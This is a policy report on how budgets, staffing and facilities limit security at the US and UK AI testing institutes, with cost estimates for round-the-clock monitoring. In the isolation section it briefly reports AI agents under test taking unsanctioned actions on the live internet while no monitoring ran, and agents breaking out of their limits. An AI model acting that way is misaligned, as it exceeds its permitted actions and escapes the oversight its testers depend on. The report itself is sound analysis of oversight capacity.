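# Budget, staffing and facility constraints on security at small AI testing institutes

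## What the institutes do, what they hold and what protecting it involves

AI testing institutes are small government bodies that examine the most capable AI models, often before the public can use them. Their staff test whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon, and how well its built-in refusals withstand determined attempts to get round them. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Neither the American nor the British institute can compel a lab to submit a model. Labs give access by agreement, and in doing so share information that a hostile state or criminal group would like to have.

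An attacker who cannot get into a lab may try a testing institute instead, particularly since one institute deals with several labs at once and may look like an easier target. The institutes run on roughly 10 to 100 million dollars a year, recruit many of their specialists from industry for short periods, and rely on a larger public body, the host department, for buildings, payroll and much of their basic computing. Most of the public evidence on whether they can protect what they receive comes from two of them, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

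### The two institutes and their agreements with labs

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, a new unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement science and technical standards. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and presented the change as a break with "censorship and regulations", though he kept the testing of cyber, biological and chemical risks among its tasks. Its name changed again in autumn 2026, after an executive order of 29 September told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but this report calls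 it CAISI throughout.

In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated its earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July by the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that the Commerce Department had taken the details of the new agreements off its website in May without explanation. In an order of 2 June, the president asked agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model. The order ruled out compulsory licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill of November 2026 that would make reviews compulsory and have developers give their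 models and information about training to the National Security Agency (NSA). The most sensitive material might therefore bypass CAISI.

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025. It also announced a partnership between the institute and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm. The AI Now Institute interpreted this as a turn towards defence and national security in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and was still part of DSIT at the end of November 2026, when its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. It has more than 100 technical staff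 and tests leading models before release under voluntary arrangements with the companies, including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. In October 2026 the government promised it a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

### Whether CAISI still sits inside NIST

CAISI's place in government determines whose networks, guards and buildings it depends on, and press reports in autumn 2026 left that place unclear. On 8 November the Associated Press called CAISI "an independent division of the Commerce Department" in a story that ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The same story reported that the head of CAISI's "parent institute" was also CAISI's acting director, which is hard to reconcile with independence from that institute.

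The official record indicates that CAISI remains part of NIST, so the Associated Press phrase is probably loose wording. When Lutnick renamed the centre, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* included a commitment that it would "continue to operate within NIST", and NIST (2025) repeated the commitment in its own announcements that June. After CAISI's director left in July 2026, a Commerce spokesperson told CyberScoop that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would continue to oversee the centre. In November 2026 NIST's *Super intelligence* still listed CAISI alongside the agency's laboratories as a channel for its own work, and NIST was announcing new guidance from "NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards".

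Who directs CAISI's senior staff has shifted. On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross (published by CNA as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Neither report describes what the officials pass on, but if it includes test results, a second set of people and networks has to keep them safe. In Congress, one bill would commission a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, and a draft of another would move it elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Transformer did not expect CAISI to move soon.

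### What an institute may hold

Access to unreleased models is the best documented item. NIST confirms that CAISI has it, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertises its own "pre-deployment access to leading AI models". An institute may hold only credentials, the keys and passwords that let its testers send requests to a model on the developer's machines. Neither institute publishes an inventory of its credentials, but AISI has advertised for an engineer to build tools for managing identities and "secrets", as such keys are called (Tech Nation, *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer*).

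Some of those credentials give access to a more dangerous version of a model than the one on sale. Labs train their models to refuse certain requests and add filters that block others, and an evaluator who wants to know the worst a model can do has to test it without either. NIST states that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. AISI has a research programme on how well safeguards prevent misuse, and it is difficult to measure a safeguard's effect without also testing the model without it. A thief with the right credential could get answers to questions about weapons without having to steal the model.

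AISI handles unpublished vulnerabilities. Transformer found that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list multiple weaknesses that AISI discovered, and none from CAISI. Until the lab fixes such a weakness, the tester's notes amount to instructions for defeating the model's defences. There is less evidence that CAISI holds such material. Its remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes looking for security flaws and hidden backdoors in foreign systems. Transformer also reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Any finished assessment that CAISI has not released is another confidential document it has to protect.

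Test questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons need protection because a good set would show an ill-intentioned reader which steps matter, and a lab that obtained it could train a model to do well on the test. CAISI helps to make such material. In October 2026, Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks that it had developed in partnership with the centre, as reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Another division of NIST has opened a testbed that evaluates models on sequestered data, which the agency keeps out of developers' reach. How much CAISI itself withholds is not public. AISI publishes many of its evaluation tools, including its testing software Inspect, so only part of its stock needs protection.

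Company documents are the hardest category to describe precisely. The AI Security Institute says its collaborations give it "privileged access" to labs' development approaches and let it support their safety decisions, which must involve some confidential information. NIST says only that CAISI's agreements support "information-sharing". More company information may follow, since US guidance of October 2026 recommends that labs notify the government when an AI agent breaks out of its limits during training or testing.

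Much of this material also passes between organisations. The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and testing, and NIST records that they have evaluated models together before release. Evaluators from other US agencies may join CAISI's tests through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. A lab that trusts one institute with a secret may therefore be trusting several organisations, and the secret is only as safe as it is at the least secure of them.

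### Model weights and RAND's security levels

A lab's most valuable asset is its models' weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies the file and has enough computing power can run the model indefinitely and strip out its safeguards. There is no public evidence that any institute stores the weights of a closed frontier model, meaning one whose developer keeps the weights to itself. AISI's recruitment comes closest to suggesting it. The Tech Nation advertisement lists "custody controls for model weights" among the engineer's duties, and a separate AISI notice is for a role detecting threats to weights and to the specialised processors that run them. These duties could concern other weights, because AISI trains and adjusts its own models, and both institutes evaluate open-weight models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which anyone may download. The advertisements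 do show that AISI wants to be able to guard weights if it has to.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, provides the usual scale for that task. It defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system should be likely to stop. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers professional hackers who act opportunistically and put limited effort into any one target. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 covers routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies, and SL5 covers those agencies when the target is among their top priorities. RAND designed the scale for labs and for weights, so applying it to an institute that holds keys, notes and documents is an analogy. The analogy is still useful because the attackers are the same, and even temporary access to a version of a model without safeguards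 is valuable to them.

### The parts of a security operation

The security operation consists of the people, tools and rooms used to prevent, detect and respond to intrusions, as distinct from written policies and compliance certificates. The table lists its main parts and the body that would ordinarily supply each one for a small institute inside a large department.

| Part | What the work involves | Usual supplier |
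|---|---|---|
| Identity and access | Giving each person an account, limiting what it opens, closing it when the person leaves | Host for office accounts, institute for test systems |
| Device and network protection | Keeping laptops, phones and office networks up to date, encrypted and free of hostile software | Mostly the host |
| Monitoring | Watching system records for signs of an intruder, ideally at every hour | Host's security operations centre |
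| Incident response | Containing a breach, finding its cause, restoring systems, telling those affected | Both |
| Vetting | Checking a person's background before access to sensitive material | Central government, through the host |
| Physical security | Guards, passes, locks, alarms and secure rooms | Host |
| Isolation of test environments | Separating a model under test from the internet and from office systems | Institute |

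AISI departs from this pattern by doing more for itself. It was already recruiting for a chief information security post in January 2024, about two months after it was founded, according to a list of vacancies from what was then the AI Safety Institute. The AI Security Institute's job board has since advertised for hands-on engineers in its own Security Engineering team, and the institute advertised for a specialist in governance, risk and compliance in *Principal GRC Engineer* (2025). It also has its own workplace technology team.

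Monitoring remains a joint effort. The detection engineer in AISI's advertisement would work with DSIT's security operations centre to "extend coverage and context", which implies that the department does the basic watching and AISI adds the part specific to AI. This division makes sense because analysts in a general government department will recognise an attack on the email system but have little cause to know what normal traffic to an unreleased model looks like, so they may miss a stolen key in use. AISI also builds on Amazon's cloud service, so a third party protects the underlying machines. The security engineer's duties include keeping AISI's controls in line with DSIT's rules and with the "shared responsibility boundaries" between them. Gaps tend to appear at such boundaries when each side believes the other is covering something.

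Vetting at the AI Security Institute (AISI) varies with the job, and the institute tells applicants that some roles need none. The two lower levels, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. When an institute recruits machine-learning researchers from abroad, its preferred candidate often cannot yet pass the check for the most sensitive work.

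For CAISI the host's share is probably larger. NIST lists testing, standards and coordination with other agencies among the centre's tasks, but does not mention security staff. NIST's Management Resources arm looks after the agency's 98 buildings (Vanek, 2026, *NIST Facilities and Boulder Campus Wildfire Preparedness*), so people responsible for the whole agency make the decisions about doors, power and secure rooms. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, but the 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments. That testing needs cleared staff, approved rooms and separate networks, which CAISI would most likely get from one of the defence, energy or intelligence bodies it already coordinates with.

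Isolation is the protection a host department is least able to supply, because few other government offices need it. It keeps intruders away from the model and keeps the model, which may be running commands and writing code as an agent, away from everyone else. During 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, and in October CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for such cases. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* groups them into five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. One practice is to confirm containment before any agent resumes work. The guidance is for developers, but NIST says it draws on CAISI's experience of running secure tests of frontier models. An institute that tests agents on its own systems would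 need the same routine and somebody on duty to carry it out.

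## How much money the institutes have

Congress has given CAISI $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, and a temporary loan raised its income to about $15 million in 2026. AISI's planned budget was £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million a year after that, until the government promised it more in October 2026. Both institutes must pay for researchers, computing and their own security staff from these sums.

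| Institute | Period | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Fiscal 2024 and 2025 | $10 million a year | Appropriated |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million of a loan | Appropriated; the loan is temporary |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2027, to 11 December 2026 | A rate of $10 million a year | Stopgap |
| CAISI | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million a year | Proposed in H.R. 9363 |
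| AISI | 2025–26 | £66 million | Planned |
| AISI | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £60 million a year | Planned |
| AISI | Announced in October 2026 | A further £120 million | Promised |

### CAISI's $10 million and its loan

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over the same period, the number of labs with CAISI agreements rose from two to five, so CAISI now has to protect more companies' secrets with the same budget.

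CAISI has no budget line of its own in law. Congress funds NIST through a few large accounts and sets out in an accompanying statement how it expects the agency to divide them. For fiscal 2026 that statement, as it appears in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, reserved "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for CAISI. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), 26 organisations, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to the software company Workday, asked the House to raise both figures. The full $10 million would be about 0.5 per cent of NIST's $1.85 billion budget.

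NIST also has limited freedom to add to this amount. Agencies covered by the 2026 act need the appropriations committees' approval to move money between the programmes Congress has listed, and must submit all such requests by July. If CAISI found a serious weakness in its systems in August, NIST would probably struggle to move a large sum from another programme to fix it before the new fiscal year.

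The remaining money comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal agencies' computer systems. The fund lent CAISI $10 million over two years, and Transformer's estimate of about $15 million for the centre's 2026 funding includes half of that loan. The loan increased CAISI's income by half, but it is a poor basis for hiring permanent security staff or signing a long contract, because it runs out after two years and repaying it would take money from later budgets.

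### Fiscal 2027

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without a full-year budget. By the end of November, Congress had enacted none of its 12 regular spending bills. The House had passed three and the Senate none, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. The main proposals give totals for NIST, and CAISI's share depends on those totals.

The president's FY2027 request would cut NIST's funding from $1,847 million to $854 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). The research account, which funds CAISI, would fall from $1,249 million to $729 million.

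For the part of NIST that includes CAISI, the House Appropriations Committee proposes almost the same amount as the president. The committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Report* (2026) recommends $1.3 billion for NIST as a whole, which is $547 million less than in 2026 but well above the president's request. The committee's bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), puts $1 billion into the research account but reserves almost $275 million of that for community projects, which are local schemes requested by individual members of Congress. About $725 million remains for NIST's own research and measurement programmes, a cut of $119 million according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The bill does not mention CAISI, so its amount depends on the committee's guidance and on NIST.

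The Senate was slower, and its Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its bills on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The committee recommends about $81 billion for the whole group of agencies that includes Commerce, Justice and the science bodies, compared with the $75 billion the president requested.

Until Congress agrees on funding, a stopgap keeps agencies running at existing levels. The current one expires on 11 December. At last year's rate, CAISI's funding for the 72 days from the start of October to that date is about $2 million. Another stopgap will most likely follow. The White House has suggested one that would last until 31 March, while some Democrats prefer February (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

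During a stopgap, CAISI could get more money only through an exception, which budget officials call an anomaly. The White House sent Congress a list of anomalies in late November. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* mentions the Golden Dome missile defence scheme and NASA's Artemis space programme among the items. Any request for a $10 million centre would have to compete for attention with projects of that size.

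### Proposals for $20 million and $100 million

In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would establish CAISI in law. The committee's draft text, *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), authorises $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032, although the centre's legal basis would expire five years after enactment. An appropriations act would still have to provide the money, so CAISI's budget could stay at $10 million even if the bill passed.

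If Congress provided the full amount, CAISI's appropriation would double, but its total funding would be only a third higher than the $15 million it had in 2026, including its loan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI continue much the same work, slightly better and on a slightly larger scale.

The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, said at a House hearing in July that CAISI would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". The draft Great American AI Act, a much broader bill that he wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise that amount, but Transformer judged that it had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

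According to Transformer, H.R. 9363 stayed at $20 million because the House Appropriations Committee sets a ceiling on what a bill may allocate to an agency, and CAISI's ceiling is currently $20 million. Accounts differ on whether anyone formally proposed more. Two people familiar with the discussions told Transformer that the rule had stopped amendments before anyone formally introduced them. FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered a $100 million amendment at the committee's meeting and then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. FedScoop's account is easier to check because it describes a public session. The two accounts could both be broadly right if Obernolte knew the amendment could not go through and raised it to put the number on record.

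His stated reason for withdrawing the amendment suggests that the $100 million was a rough indication of scale, not a costed estimate. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment and wanted to work with the chairman on the right number. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has also urged policymakers to put more money into the centre, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News.

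The administration's position is less clear. The president proposed cutting the research account that funds CAISI by 42 per cent. Three months later, at the July hearing, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". The two positions are compatible if the administration wants to protect CAISI while shrinking the rest of NIST, but those cuts would still hurt CAISI, which depends on the rest of NIST for much of its basic security.

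H.R. 9363 will lapse if it has not become law by early January 2027, when a new Congress takes office with Democrats in control of both chambers. Supporters would then have to introduce it again.

### AISI's budget to 2030

DSIT (2025) published four years of planned research budgets in October 2025. AISI's budget falls from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30, a total of £240 million over those four years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government announced the same total for AISI in its 2025 Spending Review, as part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

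AISI's budget falls by 9 per cent in cash terms, and by more after inflation. If prices rose by 2 per cent a year, the Bank of England's target, £60 million in 2029–30 would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025–26, a real cut of 16 per cent. With inflation at 3 per cent, the cut would be 19 per cent. DSIT's overall research budget grows in real terms over the same period. Of the nine organisations and programmes in the table, only AISI and the UK's contribution to EU programmes have less cash at the end of the period than in 2025–26.

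According to a footnote to AISI's line, the money reflects "planned activity to maintain current operations". The budget therefore contained no obvious allowance for a larger security team or for the growing number of models that labs want tested. AISI had been expanding until then. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 records that the institute had added technical staff and tested more than 30 models (DSIT, 2026). A team that has just grown needs more accounts, devices and vetting, and under this plan AISI would have had to pay for them from a smaller budget.

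DSIT describes the figures as a guide. It can move some money between financial years, redirect unspent programme funds and reduce support for work it thinks is not delivering. AISI could therefore gain or lose funding.

In October 2026, The Straits Times reported a further £120 million for AISI. Its effect depends on how many years it has to cover and what the government wants AISI to do with it. If the government spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, and AISI kept its planned £60 million, the institute would have £100 million a year, 50% more than in 2025–26. If the money had to last longer, or a large share were reserved for computing, it might do little more than reverse the planned decline.

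### Why the published ratios differ

In July 2026 Transformer wrote that Britain's AISI had "almost six times" CAISI's funding. In November the Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Both figures are reasonable, and they differ mainly because Transformer counted the Technology Modernization Fund loan as part of CAISI's funding.

The Associated Press used $10 million for CAISI, so its ratio implies about $80 million for AISI. That matches AISI's £60 million for 2026–27 at about $1.33 to the pound. At the same rate, the £66 million for 2025–26 is $88 million, or 5.9 times Transformer's $15 million. Neither outlet published its calculation, but these figures fit their ratios closely.

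| AISI budget | Against CAISI's $10 million | Against $15 million with the loan |
|---|---|---|
| £66 million (2025–26), about $88 million | 8.8 times | 5.9 times |
| £60 million (2026–27), about $80 million | 8.0 times | 5.3 times |

Neither ratio seems to include the extra £120 million. If AISI's funding reached £100 million a year, it would be about 13 times CAISI's current appropriation.

The higher ratio is the better guide to lasting security spending, because CAISI will still have to pay for a monitoring contract or an engineer's salary after the loan is gone. Transformer reported that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, so even with six times the money, it has less than twice as much per employee. But many security costs are fixed regardless of staff numbers, and an institute with $10 million has to pay them from a much smaller total than one with $80 million.

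### Long contracts and short budgets

US agencies usually get their money one year at a time, but security is easier to buy for several years at once. A supplier that monitors a network has to learn what normal activity looks like, and a secure room is worth building only if someone will pay to maintain it.

H.R. 8845 would make NIST's research funds available "until expended", so NIST could carry them past the end of the fiscal year, while several other Commerce programmes would have a fixed deadline of September 2028. CAISI could in principle save money from one year to cover a contract in the next, although a centre with $10 million may have little to save.

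An agency generally cannot commit money that Congress has not yet given it. If CAISI wanted a five-year security contract at $1 million a year, it could set aside the full $5 million at the start, which would take half of one year's appropriation. More realistically, it could sign for one year with four options to renew. The supplier would then have no guarantee beyond the first year and might charge more or assign less experienced staff.

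Late budgets leave agencies less time to use their money. The 2026 appropriations act became law on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year. Agencies then had 45 days, until early March, to send Congress a spending plan. NIST's plan also had to pass through the executive branch, and the timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented in June, lists it as under review there. Even an agency that met the 45-day deadline had less than seven months of the fiscal year left to work to a settled plan. The fiscal 2027 budget is also running late. Under stopgap funding, an agency can usually continue existing work but not start new projects, so a new monitoring service for CAISI might have to wait until spring.

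Funding can also stop altogether. The federal government shut down for 43 days, from 1 October to 12 November 2025, its longest full shutdown according to NerdWallet's *Lame-Duck Congress Faced With Averting Another Shutdown*. The two partial shutdowns in early 2026 should not have affected CAISI, because Commerce already had its full-year funding. During a lapse, an agency can keep some staff working to protect life and property and can keep using money left from earlier years. Whether someone continues to monitor a small centre's test systems depends on how its host applies those exceptions.

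British departments have more notice of their likely funding. AISI has planned figures to 2029–30, so it can sign a three-year contract with a fair idea of what it will have in the third year. The Treasury and Parliament still approve DSIT's funding each year. The risk for AISI is that DSIT changes its priorities within the plan.

### Overheads and the missing security line

CAISI also depends on budgets it does not control. NIST pays for guards, networks and other services shared across the agency. H.R. 8845 would let NIST transfer up to $9 million from the research account to its Working Capital Fund, which covers shared costs. If NIST's total budget falls by 30 per cent, as the House committee proposes, it would have to provide fewer shared services or charge each remaining programme more for them. CAISI's protection could therefore weaken even if it kept its full $10 million appropriation.

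The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* also calls for agencies to reduce overheads, including rent, utilities, travel and office supplies. Building alarms and server rooms depend on some of the same budgets, though the statement does not target security.

The published allocations do not show how much either institute spends on security. DSIT's plan gives AISI one figure for each year, and the congressional statement for 2026 gives CAISI a single maximum. A separate budget line for security would still miss part of the cost, because DSIT's security operations centre does some of AISI's monitoring and NIST looks after CAISI's buildings. The UK's Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026 has £210 million of funding, but that money is for public services in general.

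H.R. 9363 would slightly improve the data on American funding by requiring the Commerce Secretary to report CAISI's budget to Congress every year, though the report would not have to show security spending separately. The bill would also exempt information that companies give to CAISI from release under freedom of information law, but it sets aside no money to protect that information from theft.

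## What a security operation costs a small organisation

The cost of a basic security operation has to be estimated from the hours in a year, analysts' pay and assumptions about rooms and equipment, because there are no published figures. Keeping two analysts on duty at all hours would cost about $2.1 million a year, which is 21 per cent of CAISI's $10 million appropriation but less than 3 per cent of the roughly $80 million that AISI planned to have in 2026–27. Software, a room for classified work, outside testing and isolated test systems could bring the total to about $3.2 million.

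A small institute may still have good reasons, from its own point of view, to spend much less, because most of the damage from a theft would fall on the labs and the public. The best-known economic model of security spending produces very different results depending on whose losses the institute counts.

### Costs that do not shrink with the organisation

The cost of accounts, devices and vetting grows with staff numbers, but the largest security costs barely depend on size. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from an American non-profit research organisation, lists the work of a security operations centre as monitoring, detecting, analysing, responding to and recovering from attacks. Virtually every mature centre needs several technologies to do this. An organisation of 30 people has to do all of this work, just as one of 3,000 does.

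WA SOC's *Baseline for Security Operations*, from the Western Australian government's central security operations centre, gives a rule of thumb of two analysts plus one for every 1,000 to 2,000 employees. Under this rule, a body of 30 people needs one analyst for every 15 staff, while a body of 3,000 needs one for every 600 to 860. Two analysts cannot monitor a network day and night, but the rule takes account of the central team's oversight. The rule therefore gives a minimum for an organisation whose host does the basic monitoring, as DSIT does for AISI.

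Small public bodies often complain about the cost of security. In a survey reported by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, 72 per cent of 3,681 state, local, tribal and territorial government organisations put insufficient funding among their top five security concerns. The increasing sophistication of threats came second, at 63 per cent. People who hope for a larger budget have an incentive to cite insufficient funding, so the survey is weak evidence of how far these bodies underspend.

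### Monitoring at every hour

An employee on a 40-hour week is paid for 2,080 hours a year and is available for about 1,700 of them after 11 public holidays, 20 days of leave and about 16 days of sickness and training. A year has 8,760 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes about 5.2 people (8,760 ÷ 1,700), and staffing two takes about 10.3. Two posts are a reasonable minimum, because one analyst can investigate an alert while the other keeps watching.

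Published estimates are close to this. The *SOC Budget & Staffing Guide*, an open handbook by one individual, assumes 1,670 working hours per person a year and arrives at 5.25 people for each round-the-clock post. It uses the same division, so it confirms the method more than it adds evidence. Security Magazine puts the minimum at ten people for a round-the-clock operation and three for one that covers only business hours.

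Many teams are smaller than the arithmetic suggests. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reported that 79 per cent of security operations centres run at all hours, yet the most common size for a fully staffed centre is between two and ten people. A team of six could keep one post filled at all hours, but a team of three is too small. Some of these centres presumably have one analyst on duty at night, pay an outside firm to cover part of the week or ask staff to answer alerts from home, so a centre counted as running at all hours may have nobody at a screen at night.

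The cost depends mainly on pay. At an illustrative $200,000 per person, including benefits and overheads, the 10.3 people needed to staff two posts cost $2.06 million a year. UnderDefense (2026), a company that sells security monitoring, estimates $100,000 to $180,000 a year for each analyst and $50,000 to $250,000 a year for a licence for the software that collects and searches system records. At those prices, the two posts and the software would cost between $1.1 million and $2.1 million a year. UnderDefense benefits commercially if an in-house team looks expensive, which is a reason not to treat its upper figure as a minimum.

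An AI testing institute would probably still pay near the top of the range or above it, because it would want analysts who can obtain clearance and learn what normal traffic to an unreleased model looks like. UnderDefense says large companies offer security specialists packages of more than $200,000. It also says people who work overnight and at weekends earn a premium of 15 to 30 per cent. About half the hours in a week fall between midnight and 8 a.m. or at a weekend, so the premium would add roughly 8 to 16 per cent to the wage bill if the quoted pay does not already include it. British salaries are generally lower, so AISI might pay less than these dollar figures imply.

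Covering only business hours costs far less than covering the whole week. Three people at $200,000 each cost $600,000, but in a normal office week they cover only 40 of the 168 hours. An intruder who gets in at 5 p.m. on a Friday has 64 hours before anyone looks at the alerts. Automatic blocking can stop some attacks in that time, but it works less well against someone using a valid stolen key, because their requests may look much like a tester's.

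### The shift pattern at NIST's reactor

NIST already has a research reactor, at its Center for Neutron Research, that needs staff at every hour it is running. James Adams, the centre's director, described its staffing in March 2026, in the same slides as Vanek's account of NIST's buildings. The reactor needs at least three licensed operators on each of four shifts, a minimum of 12 people. The centre would like four operators on each shift, and a fifth shift so that operators have time to train.

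If four crews share a 168-hour week, each covers 42 hours, which leaves no time for holidays, illness or training. A fifth crew cuts the average to 33.6 hours a week, or about 1,750 hours a year, close to the 1,700 assumed above. Five crews of three make 15 operators, or five for each position. At a reactor, four crews can catch up on leave during shutdowns for refuelling and repairs, but analysts who monitor a network have no equivalent pause.

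Adams described the number of licensed operators as "critically low". If trainees passed their licence exams that summer, the centre would have just enough people to run the reactor around the clock, and any departure would affect operations. He said government pay limited recruitment because operators could earn more elsewhere. When NIST advertised for operators, it cited "a severe shortage of candidates" as its reason for using direct-hire authority, which lets agencies hire faster when candidates are scarce.

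The National Academies' *Panel Conclusions and Recommendations* (2026), part of an independent assessment of the centre, calls for enough staff for five shifts and a plan for retirements and departures. The panel concluded that tight budgets had prevented the centre from recruiting for core capabilities. If NIST finds it hard to fill about 15 posts at a facility of national importance, CAISI would probably also find it hard to recruit ten analysts for a centre with a much smaller budget.

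Security analysts are scarce too. A shortage of skilled staff was the top operational challenge in SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 SOC Survey* (2026), although Infosecurity Magazine reported that only 14 per cent of practitioners chose it as their main one. The survey covered 444 practitioners and 69 security executives, and 36 per cent of the executives (only about 25 people) described management's engagement with staffing needs as insufficient or absent. Most of the respondents do not work for governments, and many of their employers can raise salaries more easily than NIST can.

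But the reactor cannot run with too few operators, and everyone who had booked time on it notices, whereas a testing institute with too few analysts can keep testing models while nobody watches its systems at night, perhaps until an intruder has already gone. A budget cut is therefore easier to hide in monitoring than in most other parts of the work.

### Software, rooms, outside tests and isolation

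The other parts of a security operation have no standard price, because their cost depends on their size and on how much the host department already provides. Except for monitoring software, the amounts in this part of the estimate are assumptions for a modest version of each, at the same $200,000 per employee. The $150,000 for monitoring software is the midpoint of the UnderDefense range.

A room for classified work needs sound-resistant construction, alarms, controlled entry and separate networks, and an official has to accredit it before use. If the room cost $2 million to build and lasted ten years, construction would average $200,000 a year, and a security officer to run it would cost another $200,000 a year. The first year would be the hardest for CAISI, because construction alone would take a fifth of its appropriation. CAISI would probably use another agency's room, however, and avoid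 most of that cost.

An organisation can also pay specialists to try to break into its systems and report how they did it, which is called a penetration test. A test by three people over four weeks takes 60 working days. An employee who costs $200,000 a year and works 1,700 hours costs about $940 a day, so a firm that charged double would bill roughly $113,000. One test a year of the office systems and one of the systems that run models would cost about $230,000. The institute's own engineers would then have to fix the weaknesses found.

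Isolating test systems also has a continuing cost. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, AI agents under test took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, which the institute had deliberately let them access, and no monitoring built for the evaluation was running at the time. AISI is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring, which skilled staff must build and maintain.

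Cutting off all internet access would be the cheapest form of isolation, but some tests need agents to download tools or behave as a real attacker would. Engineers then have to decide which connections each test can use, and revise the list when the test or the model changes. Two engineers would cost $400,000 a year. This figure excludes extra computing and the time researchers lose to tighter controls, so it is probably the least reliable in the estimate.

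| Part | Assumed yearly cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Round-the-clock monitoring, two posts | $2.06 million | 10.3 people at $200,000 |
| Monitoring software | $0.15 million | Midpoint of the UnderDefense range |
| Room for classified work | $0.40 million | $2 million over ten years, plus one officer |
| Two penetration tests | $0.23 million | 60 working days each |
| Isolation of test systems | $0.40 million | Two engineers |
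| Total | $3.24 million | |

The total leaves out a chief security officer, compliance staff, vetting and the cost of recovering from a breach. It also leaves out laptops, email and guards, on the assumption that the host department handles them.

### The same bill at four budget sizes

The next table compares this total and the costs of three cheaper arrangements with CAISI's appropriation ($10 million), the amount in H.R. 9363 ($20 million), roughly what AISI planned to have ($80 million) and Obernolte's figure for CAISI's eventual needs ($100 million).

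| Arrangement | Yearly cost | $10 million | $20 million | $80 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business hours only, three people | $0.60 million | 6% | 3% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| One post at every hour | $1.03 million | 10% | 5% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
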